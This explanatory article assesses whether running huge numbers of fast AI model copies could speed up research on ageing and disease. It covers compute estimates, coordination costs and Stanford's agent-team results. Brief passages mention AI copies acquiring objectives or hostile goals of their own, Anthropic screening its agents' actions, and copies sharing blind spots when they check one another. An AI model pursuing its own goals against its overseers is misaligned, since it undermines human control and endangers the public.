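# Using many fast AI copies to speed up research on ageing and disease: feasibility and safety

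## The proposal and the research it would speed up

Biomedical research is slow. A new drug commonly takes more than a decade to reach patients, and most candidates never do. Several people who build or fund artificial intelligence have proposed speeding up this research by training an AI model that matches or beats the best human scientists, then running a very large number of copies at once to work on cancer, Alzheimer's disease, ageing and other health problems.

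A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a developer can start as many sessions from the same weights as the available computers can run. A copy becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the controls of a laboratory robot, and lets it work through many steps on its own. The proposal is to use huge numbers of these agents, each faster than a person. How much they could achieve depends on how much of medical research is thinking rather than waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond.

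### Amodei's forecast

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology and programming. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and directing people. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can then run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and Amodei calls them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

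Amodei guesses that such a system could make major biological discoveries at ten times the present rate or more. Progress that would have taken human biologists 50 to 100 years would then be made within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival. He expects the results to include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He gets the lifespan figure by extending the trend of the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years. Much of that rise, as he concedes, came from preventing childhood deaths, so it is a poor guide to slowing ageing in the old.

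Amodei calls these numbers guesses, and he writes that his list of results has no rigorous methodology behind it and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to AI models and gains when investors and customers believe that AI may cure cancer. He acknowledges this problem, and says he talks mostly about risks partly because AI companies that advertise the benefits can sound like propagandists. The figure of 5 to 10 years does not come from a study, so the forecast is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

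### What more intelligence can buy

That reasoning borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much faster a research field would move if it had more or better intelligence and nothing else changed. When intelligence becomes plentiful, other inputs limit how fast research moves, and he names five of them.

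The most obvious limit is the speed of the outside world. Niko McCarty, a biology writer who replied to Amodei, notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that human cells divide about once a day, and that copying a piece of DNA and getting it into living cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. A million copies of a model could plan experiments on those cells in an afternoon but would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

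Research can also lack the data it needs. Amodei gives an example from his past work on mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies the proteins in a sample. It produces plenty of measurements, but they don't show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or at what stage of the cell's life. Better analysis can recover only some of this missing information.

Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are hard to predict, however capable the predictor is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days. Living things pose a related difficulty because their parts overlap in function. McCarty describes an experiment in which scientists deleted the gene for the protein Akt1 in mice. About 40 per cent of the mice died as newborns,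 but the rest survived and looked entirely normal, probably because related proteins took over its function.

Humans also impose constraints. The law requires trials in people before a company may sell a drug, and those trials need volunteers, consent and oversight. Amodei thinks some of this is needless bureaucracy, but he assumes a well-behaved AI would respect the rules.

His last factor is physical law. His examples (the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit) come from outside medicine. One biomedical example is that oxygen diffuses only a fraction of a millimetre through living tissue, so a larger lump of laboratory-grown tissue dies at its centre unless it has something like blood vessels.

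That case also illustrates a distinction Amodei relies on heavily. Researchers cannot change how oxygen diffuses, but they can try to grow the vessels. Over time, he argues, intelligence makes it possible to get around many of the limits. For example, a new cell culture method can replace an animal experiment, or a better instrument can supply the missing data. He therefore expects the other inputs to limit powerful AI severely at first and less later.

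Critics have called this picture both too cautious and too optimistic. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, without arguing why progress would stop there. Amodei does expect AI to build better AI, but he thinks the effect on science would be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would still limit it. McCarty doubts that even Amodei's version could work at full strength in biology today. He writes that many of the bottlenecks are biophysical and that the high-quality data needed to train such a system are scarce. Biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene put into a bacterium will yield a working protein without trying it. The disagreement is about how far better reasoning can replace experiments,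 which nobody has yet had the means to find out.

### A biologist or a tool

Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that performs all the tasks of a human one. It would choose the question, design the experiment, and have laboratory robots or people carry it out, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new ways of measuring. It could therefore influence every stage of research, including the choice of experiments, as well as shorten the analysis. Many biologists have long been sceptical of AI because, they say, software can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve bad data. Amodei thinks this objection applies to tools for analysis, not to the system he describes.

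Amodei argues that better direction matters so much because a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are general techniques. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He observes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, that many of the projects began as inexpensive afterthoughts, and that some of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. He takes this as a sign that talent was scarcer than money or laboratory time.

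CRISPR is his main example of delay, but it supports him less well than he suggests. He says biologists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. But in 1987 they had described only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Experiments did not show that these sequences help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and the clues came from comparing genomes that nobody had sequenced in the 1980s. A brilliant reader of the literature might have saved some of those 25 years, but hardly all of them. The example also relies on hindsight. Neglected ideas become famous when they later succeed, but nobody has counted those that deserved neglect, and a virtual biologist would have to tell the two apart in advance.

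### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Holden Karnofsky made the case before Amodei. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, published in August 2021, he described PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thought that the scarcity of human minds holds innovation back. In his view, AI systems that could do all of the work of research would remove this limit, because they could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and use their discoveries to make more such systems. He warned in the same post that they might acquire objectives of their own.

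Within three months Karnofsky had published a follow-up, *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the main gap in his argument. If AI automated 99 per cent of research but could not run the experiments or get regulatory clearance for them, the remaining 1 per cent might hold up everything else. Karnofsky accepted the point, but replied that fully automating a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels and mining robots, could be enough for explosive growth. That reply is little help to medicine, because medical researchers cannot switch to a field that doesn't involve patients.

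The boldest public claim comes from Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025, Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. In his own post about the interview, which ETV Bharat quoted in *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, he wrote more cautiously that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease".

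Hassabis had expected his drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, to have its first drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. When the company announced a 5 billion dollar funding round, it was still moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

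Amodei returned to the subject in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says it could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear. The dangers he lists include that the country might have hostile goals of its own, or that it might be obedient, so that terrorists could hire it. He worries about the same abilities that would make the copies useful against disease.

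OpenAI, which also sells AI models, made its case in April 2026. Its paper, *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures*, emphasises breadth of knowledge. Biomedicine has split into more than 20 fields, each with its own journals and vocabulary, and a model trained on all of them could translate between specialists who no longer understand one another. OpenAI reports that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, roughly 75 per cent of them to find, compare and summarise literature and roughly 25 per cent to support analysis. Most of that use is closer to the tool the sceptics describe than to Amodei's virtual biologist.

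### From target to approved treatment

Researchers developing a treatment start with a target, usually a protein, that they believe plays a part in the disease. In Alzheimer's disease, they have often targeted beta-amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains. They then look for a substance that acts on the target, often by screening very large collections of chemicals. Chemists alter the most promising candidates until they reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do little damage elsewhere.

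In the preclinical stage that follows, researchers test the candidate in cells and animals to learn whether it seems to work, what dose is harmful, and how the body breaks it down. If the results look good, the company asks a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, for permission to test it in people.

Those tests usually come in three phases. A Phase I trial gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to check that it is safe and to find a tolerable dose. Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients and looks for the first signs of benefit. In Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random, receive the new drug or a comparison (a placebo or the existing treatment) to confirm any benefit and catch less common side effects. The company then submits its evidence, and the regulator decides whether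 doctors may prescribe the drug.

OpenAI gives 12 to 15 years for the full path and a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part. Subtracting the clinical part and the FDA's review, which now takes about 10 months, leaves about three to six years for everything before the first human volunteer. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with a range. Designing a drug in weeks, as Hassabis promises, would save part of those three to six years but would not shorten the trials.

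Most candidates also fail. By OpenAI's figures, only 7.9 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase I reach approval. Failures account for about 75 per cent of development costs, according to a 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Estimates of the total cost per approved drug vary widely. A 2023 review, *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, reports a median of 985 million dollars from public data and a mean of around 2.8 billion from the confidential records of ten large companies. Choosing better candidates could therefore be worth more than speed, because a drug that fails in Phase III has already used up most of the time and money.

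### Eroom's law

Drug development has become far less efficient over the past 70 years, an awkward fact for anyone who hopes to speed it up with technology. The number of new drugs the FDA approves per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. OpenAI puts the total fall at roughly 80-fold. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts it at roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, which matches a halving every nine years.

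Laboratory tools improved greatly over the same decades. The first human genome took more than ten years to sequence and cost three billion dollars; by 2016, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, sequencing a genome took a few days and cost a thousand dollars. An essay by Markov Bio reports that one family of methods for measuring gene activity in single cells went from processing 50,000 worm cells at a time in 2017 to four million human cells in 2020. According to OpenAI, chemists became about 800 times more productive at making new compounds to test.

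The popular explanation for why drug research has become inefficient is that researchers made the easy discoveries first. Scannell and Bosley, in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), find this unsatisfying. It may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were, and it risks being circular, because people infer from the inefficiency that the remaining discoveries are harder, then use that difficulty to explain the inefficiency. They distinguish this explanation from what they call the "better than the Beatles" problem. Old drugs stay on the market, often as cheap generics, so a new pill for high blood pressure has to beat several good ones to be worth selling. Each success therefore lowers the value of the next drug without making it harder to find. The 2012 paper also blamed regulators, who tighten their demands after each safety failure and seldom relax them.

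Scannell and Bosley attribute the fall in drug output to the quality of the tests. Companies choose candidates by their results in cells and animals, and those results are useful only so far as they match what happens in people, a property known as predictive validity. Where a test matched well, researchers used it to find good drugs and then moved on to other diseases, so the diseases still without good treatments are disproportionately the ones with poor tests. Screening a thousand times more chemicals with a misleading test mostly produces more candidates that fail in patients, which would explain how output could fall for 60 years while the tools improved.

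OpenAI favours another explanation, the burden of knowledge, in which each generation has more to learn, specialises more narrowly and sees less of the whole. If that is the main cause, millions of copies that have read everything are close to an ideal remedy. But if Scannell and Bosley are right, the copies would need to build better tests, as Amodei hopes they would, before more ideas did much good.

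Eroom's law cannot settle whether many AI copies would speed up research, because sequencing and screening became cheaper but scientific judgement has never become a thousand times more abundant. The nearest precedent is the growth in the number of researchers. OpenAI cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort kept rising across industries while research productivity in the United States fell 41-fold from the 1930s. But each added researcher needed years of training and could master only a small part of the field, whereas every copy of a model starts with everything the model has learned.

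## How many copies could run, and how fast

Amodei's claim that a company could run millions of copies of a powerful AI rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training a model therefore has enough chips to run a great many copies.

### From training to running

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. The computer produces each token by passing the preceding text through the model's weights, also called parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore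 takes about 6PD operations.

A cluster of chips that finishes this job in T seconds performs 6PD/T operations a second. After training, the company can use the same cluster to generate text at a cost of 2P operations per token:

tokens per second = (6PD / T) ÷ 2P = 3D / T

The number of copies a developer could run on its training cluster does not depend on the size of the model. A bigger model takes more computing power to run, but the developer also needed a bigger cluster to train it in the same time.

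For illustration, let D be 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 405B model according to Ceramic's *The yield rate of large training clusters*, and let T be a round 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster could then generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. Because that total is fixed, the cluster could run 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, or 52,000 copies at 100. A developer who trained on the same data in 50 days would have a cluster twice as large, which could run twice as many copies at either speed.

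### What changes the answer

The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as at training, but they usually aren't. In training, the computer processes a whole passage at once. In generation, it produces a copy's tokens one after another and fetches the model's weights from memory for each step, so the chips spend much of their time waiting. Ceramic puts typical training efficiency at 40 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 per cent for running models. At 10 per cent instead of 40, the estimate falls from 520,000 copies to 130,000.

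Companies limit this waste by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them for many copies at the same time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models batching for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. With short requests, the rack's total output keeps rising until it serves about 870 users at once. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed limits output, so extra users only slow everyone down.

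Because of batching, running copies very fast also greatly reduces their total output. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives an example of 1,000 chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. Dean expected an AI company to design chips of this kind for itself by 2027. The company could run as many as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or choose speed and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by about 93 per cent. This happens because only ten copies share each fetch of the weights in the faster setup, and nearly all the memory traffic is used to load the weights.

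Long contexts also take up memory. A model's context is the text it has in view, and the computer stores intermediate results for every token of that text, separately for each copy. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if each request came with 8,000 tokens of context. With 128,000 tokens, the estimate drops fortyfold, to 500 million. A research agent that keeps a dozen papers in view is at the 128,000-token end of that range.

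Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the arithmetic in both training and generation. The formula still holds if P counts only the active parameters. But the chips must keep all the parameters in memory, because the next token may use different ones.

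Some techniques have the opposite effect. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Specialised chips can also make each copy much faster. By Dean's figures, a dinner-plate-sized chip from Cerebras moves data about 5,800 times as fast as Nvidia's H100. But it costs two to three million dollars and holds only 44 gigabytes, so the weights of Kimi K2.6 alone would fill twelve.

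### How fast one copy works

In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 generated 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 generated 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 50 to 60. How these speeds compare with a person's depends on what the person is doing.

Amodei bases his figure of 10 to 100 times human speed on the observation that AI systems read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. He adds that larger models tend to slow generation down while better chips speed it up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out up to 2024. This seems to have continued, since a 500-word page takes about 17 seconds at 40 tokens a second.

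People think faster than they write, though. Epoch AI takes 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, which comes to about 8 tokens a second, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. By that measure, the models of May 2026 ran at about four to seven times human speed.

Even this may overstate how much faster the copies would work, because today's models write out pages of reasoning before they act. A copy that writes a hundred times faster than a scientist won't necessarily finish a day's work a hundred times sooner. In tests by the nonprofit METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, according to Epoch AI. Generating that many at 40 a second would take between 42 minutes and seven hours. The real times were probably shorter, since some of those tokens may have been text the model read, and models read much faster than they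 write. Newer models may also need fewer tokens.

### Estimates, and what runs today

Published estimates of how many copies could run differ widely, mostly because they use different conversions from tokens to human work. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's models processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per human day gives about 80 million "digital workers". Dividing it instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 used per human day of work on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do.

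Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on one H100 chip does as much as an hour of expert work, again only on tasks that models can manage. At that rate, the roughly four million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at any moment. Epoch AI gets almost as many workers from the 480,000 H100-equivalents it thinks OpenAI used to run models. Its figure for workers per chip is higher partly because it assumes that machines run 24 hours a day and people work eight.

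The lower end of Amodei's claim looks feasible on these numbers. A million copies thinking at ten times human speed would need about 83 million tokens a second, or 16 times the output of the illustrative cluster. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips, so 16 clusters of that size would contain about 250,000. If generation is only a quarter as efficient as training, the copies would need about a million chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2025. However, a powerful AI may need much more computing per token than Llama 3 did. At 100 times human speed, a million copies would need more than ten times as many chips, because running so fast is less efficient.

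Actual deployments are smaller. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screens the agents' actions before they take effect, and it counted more than a billion screening decisions that month. If those all concerned the same 30,000 agents, each one acted at least about once every 80 seconds on average.

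Running time is a poor measure of results. By August, the agents that Anthropic's staff directed interactively were running for six times as many hours as the staff worked, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on an internal company study. The report cautions that these are hours of computing and tool use, which may or may not have produced anything useful. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data gives a better indication. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doubling coincided with the use of tens of thousands of agents, but some of it may have had other causes, and AI development, unlike much research on ageing and disease, doesn't involve waiting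 for cells to grow.

### Cost and power

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of an agent's annual cost. Epoch AI calculates that 300 dollars buys about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7, or 60 dollars per million tokens written, assuming that the agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes and gets a discount on most of the reading. An agent writing 40 tokens a second without a break would produce 1.26 billion tokens in a year and cost about 76,000 dollars. Kimi K2.6, at 35 tokens a second, would cost about 13,000 dollars. Real agents often wait for programs or people, and one that wrote for a quarter of the time would cost a quarter as much.

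Smaller models are far cheaper. In *What is the best way to calculate cost per 1M tokens* (2026), NVIDIA claims that running GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model, on its B200 chips costs two cents per million tokens. At that rate, a year of nonstop writing would cost about 25 dollars. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an incentive to quote a low number, and the low price only helps if the model can do the research.

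A new drug typically costs 985 million dollars to develop, which at Opus prices would pay for about 13,000 agents for a year. A million agents would cost 76 billion dollars a year, which only a very large company or a government could afford.

These prices may rise. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them from a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. More efficient models may make up for some of the shortage. The leading developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips, since *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that others control much of the supply. Still, a company that set a million copies to work on ageing would have to divert chips from paying customers.

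The power each copy uses also depends heavily on context length. Dean puts the peak draw of a B200 chip in a data centre at 1,700 watts. At that rate, all the GB200 and GB300 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would draw about 5.8 gigawatts. If they ran copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second, each copy would use about 10 watts with a short context and 400 with a long one. A million copies with long contexts would therefore need about 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station, and copies of a larger model would need more.

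### A thousand copies are not a thousand scientists

Suppose a research problem consists of a thousand steps, each taking an hour and each depending on the one before. One copy working a thousand times faster would finish in an hour. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would take a thousand hours, because only one could work at a time. If the problem is to extract one number from each of a thousand papers, and each paper takes an hour at ordinary speed, both arrangements would finish in an hour. The fast copy is at least as good on both problems, but nobody can build it. The chips Dean imagines would speed up a copy only 30-fold, and at great cost. Developers can add copies much more easily than speed, so the proposal depends on how well medical research divides into parallel tasks.

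Amodei believes that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so copies could work on hundreds of them at once, though he concedes that some have to wait for earlier ones to supply the tools or knowledge. Returns to parallel research diminish at some point, and even a project that divides neatly needs someone to divide it and combine the results.

Coordinating many copies takes a lot of computation. If every copy talks to every other, 10 copies form 45 communicating pairs and 1,000 copies form 499,500. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the number of tokens its teams used grew with the square of the number of agents. With more agents, performance at first improved as they corrected one another, then fell as they repeated themselves and pursued conflicting lines of reasoning. The best team size depended on the task. In abstract algebra and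 formal logic, going from one agent to eight cut accuracy by about 27 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. In recalling facts, performance fell at first as teams grew, then partly recovered.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) measures the cost of coordination more directly. It compares a team of agents, each given part of the information needed for a task, with a single agent given all of it. Teams of two lost 15 to 49 per cent of the single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80 to 100 per cent on the harder tasks. Those tasks weren't much harder for the single agent, so most of the loss came from the agents' failure to combine what they knew. The test is severe for teams because one agent could hold the entire problem. No agent can hold the whole medical literature, so some division of labour is unavoidable there.

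More agents can still produce more in total. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20, and most models completed more tasks, but the groups became less efficient. On the paper's measure of efficiency, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent and o3-mini from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent. The agents fell behind because having more partners meant handling more requests.

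Better organisation helps agents work together. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a pattern in agents like the one in Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. Adding a few agents made each one more efficient at first, but communication overhead then brought diminishing returns. Structured coordination kept that overhead down. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared five ways of organising agents across six benchmarks and found that errors spread more readily where no central agent checked the work. Teams also added less when a single agent was already good at the task, and teamwork created extra overhead on tasks that needed many tools. Neither of these last two results is encouraging for biomedical research, where agents would be very capable and would constantly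 use databases, analysis software and laboratory robots.

These experiments involved small teams on short tasks, and 50 agents is far fewer than Anthropic's 30,000 or the 37,000 in a system Stanford researchers built. A very large population can avoid most of the communication overhead if its members work on separate problems. A thousand copies, each studying a different protein, hardly need to communicate. They will have more trouble with a single hard question, such as why an Alzheimer's drug clears amyloid but helps patients so little.

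Copies all start with the same knowledge, so they can pass on what they learn more easily than human scientists can. When one discovers that a reagent is unreliable, it can record this in a file that all the others read. Developers can also train the next version of the model on what the copies learned, whereas a human laboratory loses much of its experience whenever a student graduates.

The same uniformity makes a thousand copies less varied than a thousand scientists. Human researchers have different teachers and favourite methods, and some of them will pursue an idea that the rest consider foolish. Copies of one model tend to favour the same ideas and miss the same flaws. If five independent reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing an error, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If five copies miss errors for the same reason, that chance can be as high as 1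 in 5. Shared errors are also a safety problem when copies check one another's work. Developers can introduce some variety with different instructions, random variation in the output, or models from several companies, but running more copies of the same model does little to correct an assumption that they all share.

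## What teams of AI agents have found so far

Since 2025, several groups have given real biomedical problems to AI agents, often organised into teams. The agents can search databases, read papers and run analysis software, but people still do almost all the laboratory work. The results therefore give an early idea of what many copies can contribute by reading and reasoning alone.

### Stanford's Virtual Biotech

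The largest of these teams is the Virtual Biotech, which James Zou, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, and his colleagues modelled on a drug company. Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) described it in a February preprint, *The Virtual Biotech*, and *Science* published the work on 17 September.

In Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, a person asks a question, such as whether a certain protein would make a good target for lung cancer drugs. A lead agent, acting as chief scientific officer, agrees on the scope with that person and divides the work among specialist agents. One might study human genetics while others study gene activity in single cells, drug safety or past trials, each with its own databases and software. According to the project's website, a reviewer agent checks the methods and claims and asks for more analysis where the evidence is incomplete. The lead agent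 then combines the findings in a report.

In their largest demonstration, the researchers studied what distinguishes drugs that succeed in clinical trials from drugs that fail. This takes a lot of reading, because companies report results in many places or not at all. Spider's Web's *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the system a list of 55,984 trials, and it started 37,075 agents, each to read the records of one trial. An agent looked first in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. If it found no result there, it searched for a journal article, and then for company announcements and regulators' documents. It worked out whether the trial had met its goal, collected the reported side effects and entered everything in a standard format.

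This took about six hours. The researchers calculated that one agent working alone would have needed 1,839 hours, or about three minutes per trial. If so, an average of only about 300 agents were working at any moment, and 37,075 is the total number of short sessions. The task was close to ideal for a large number of copies because each agent worked on a separate trial.

Other agents then looked up each drug's target and used atlases of gene activity in single cells to see where in the body the target occurs. Zhang and colleagues report that drugs aimed at genes active mainly in one type of cell were 40 per cent more likely than others to move from Phase I to Phase II and 48 per cent more likely to reach the market, and that their rate of adverse events was 32 per cent lower. This makes biological sense, since a drug whose target occurs in few types of cell should disturb fewer healthy cells.

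The agents found these associations by looking back at past trials. Nobody had assigned drugs to specific or unspecific targets at random, so the successful drugs may have had other advantages. Antibodies, for example, may be more likely to have a specific target and also more likely to succeed for unrelated reasons. Companies may also have backed some targets more persistently than others, because the move to Phase II depends on budgets and business plans as well as results. The mix of diseases probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports the pattern in cancer and in brain, heart, kidney and lung conditions. A better test would be to predict the results of trials still running. Many trials finish every year, so the first answers could come fairly soon.

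Even if specific targets do cause the difference, most drugs would still fail. OpenAI gives an average approval rate of 7.9 per cent for drugs entering Phase I, and raising that rate by 48 per cent would bring it to only 11.7 per cent. The increase would be valuable, though, given how much failures cost.

### The lung cancer proposal

The Stanford team also asked the system to evaluate B7-H3, a protein that had interested cancer researchers for years, as a target in lung cancer. The agents found that B7-H3 is abundant in fibroblasts, which are connective-tissue cells, near the tumours. Their analysis suggested that these fibroblasts help suppress the immune attack on the cancer. The agents proposed an antibody-drug conjugate, which is a highly toxic drug attached to an antibody. The antibody binds to B7-H3, so the drug kills cells that carry the protein and spares most others.

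The system had used only information from before January 2025. In August 2025 the FDA gave ifinatamab deruxtecan, an antibody-drug conjugate against B7-H3, "breakthrough therapy" status, which is meant to speed up the development of promising drugs. The Stanford team described this as independent validation of its target and drug concept, according to Business Today.

It is weak validation. Business Today's date for the company's strategy, August 2025, is actually when the FDA granted the status, according to Daiichi Sankyo's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Granted Priority Review in the U.S*. Daiichi Sankyo, the Japanese company that discovered the drug, began testing it in people in 2019, so anyone who searched the literature before January 2025 could have found the idea there. The agents may have worked it out from the biological data, but the cut-off date doesn't prove that they did. According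 to the preprint's abstract, the agents also identified opportunities for "differentiation". In the drug industry, that usually means setting a product apart from its competitors, so the agents probably knew that competitors existed.

The similar drug is also unproven. On 25 September 2026, eight days after the *Science* paper appeared, OncLive's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC* (2026) reported that Daiichi Sankyo and its partner Merck had withdrawn their application to sell it in the United States. After discussions with the FDA, the companies accepted that their data, including those from a Phase II trial, did not meet the requirements for accelerated approval. This faster route lets the FDA approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A Phase III trial comparing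 the drug with chemotherapy has nearly finished enrolling patients, according to Daiichi Sankyo's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Biologics License Application for Certain Patients*, and may still show a benefit. No drug aimed at B7-H3 is currently approved. The agents' proposal matches one that experienced drug developers thought worth pursuing, but nobody yet knows whether either will work well enough.

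In a third demonstration, the agents examined a failed trial of the drug vixarelimab for ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. They suggested that the drug blocked one signal while related signals continued to have the same effect. Similar redundancy let many mice survive without Akt1. The agents proposed using a broader biological marker to choose patients for future trials. No trial has done this yet, and Stanford describes the system's output in general as hypotheses that need further testing.

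### Proposals that reached the laboratory

Zou's group had already done a laboratory test of a much smaller team of agents, the Virtual Lab. It asked the agents to design molecules that would bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. One agent acted as principal investigator and ran meetings with agents acting as biologists, chemists and computer scientists, while another looked for errors. The agents chose to work on nanobodies, which are smaller than ordinary antibodies and easier to design on a computer. They then selected software tools for predicting how proteins fold and bind, and wrote the code to connect them.

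The result was 92 candidates, all altered versions of four known nanobodies. Researchers at Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, made and tested them. Several gave promising results, and two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026). *Nature* published the work in July 2025. Good binding is a useful early result, but to work as a treatment, a nanobody must also stop the virus from infecting cells, last long enough in the body and do no harm.

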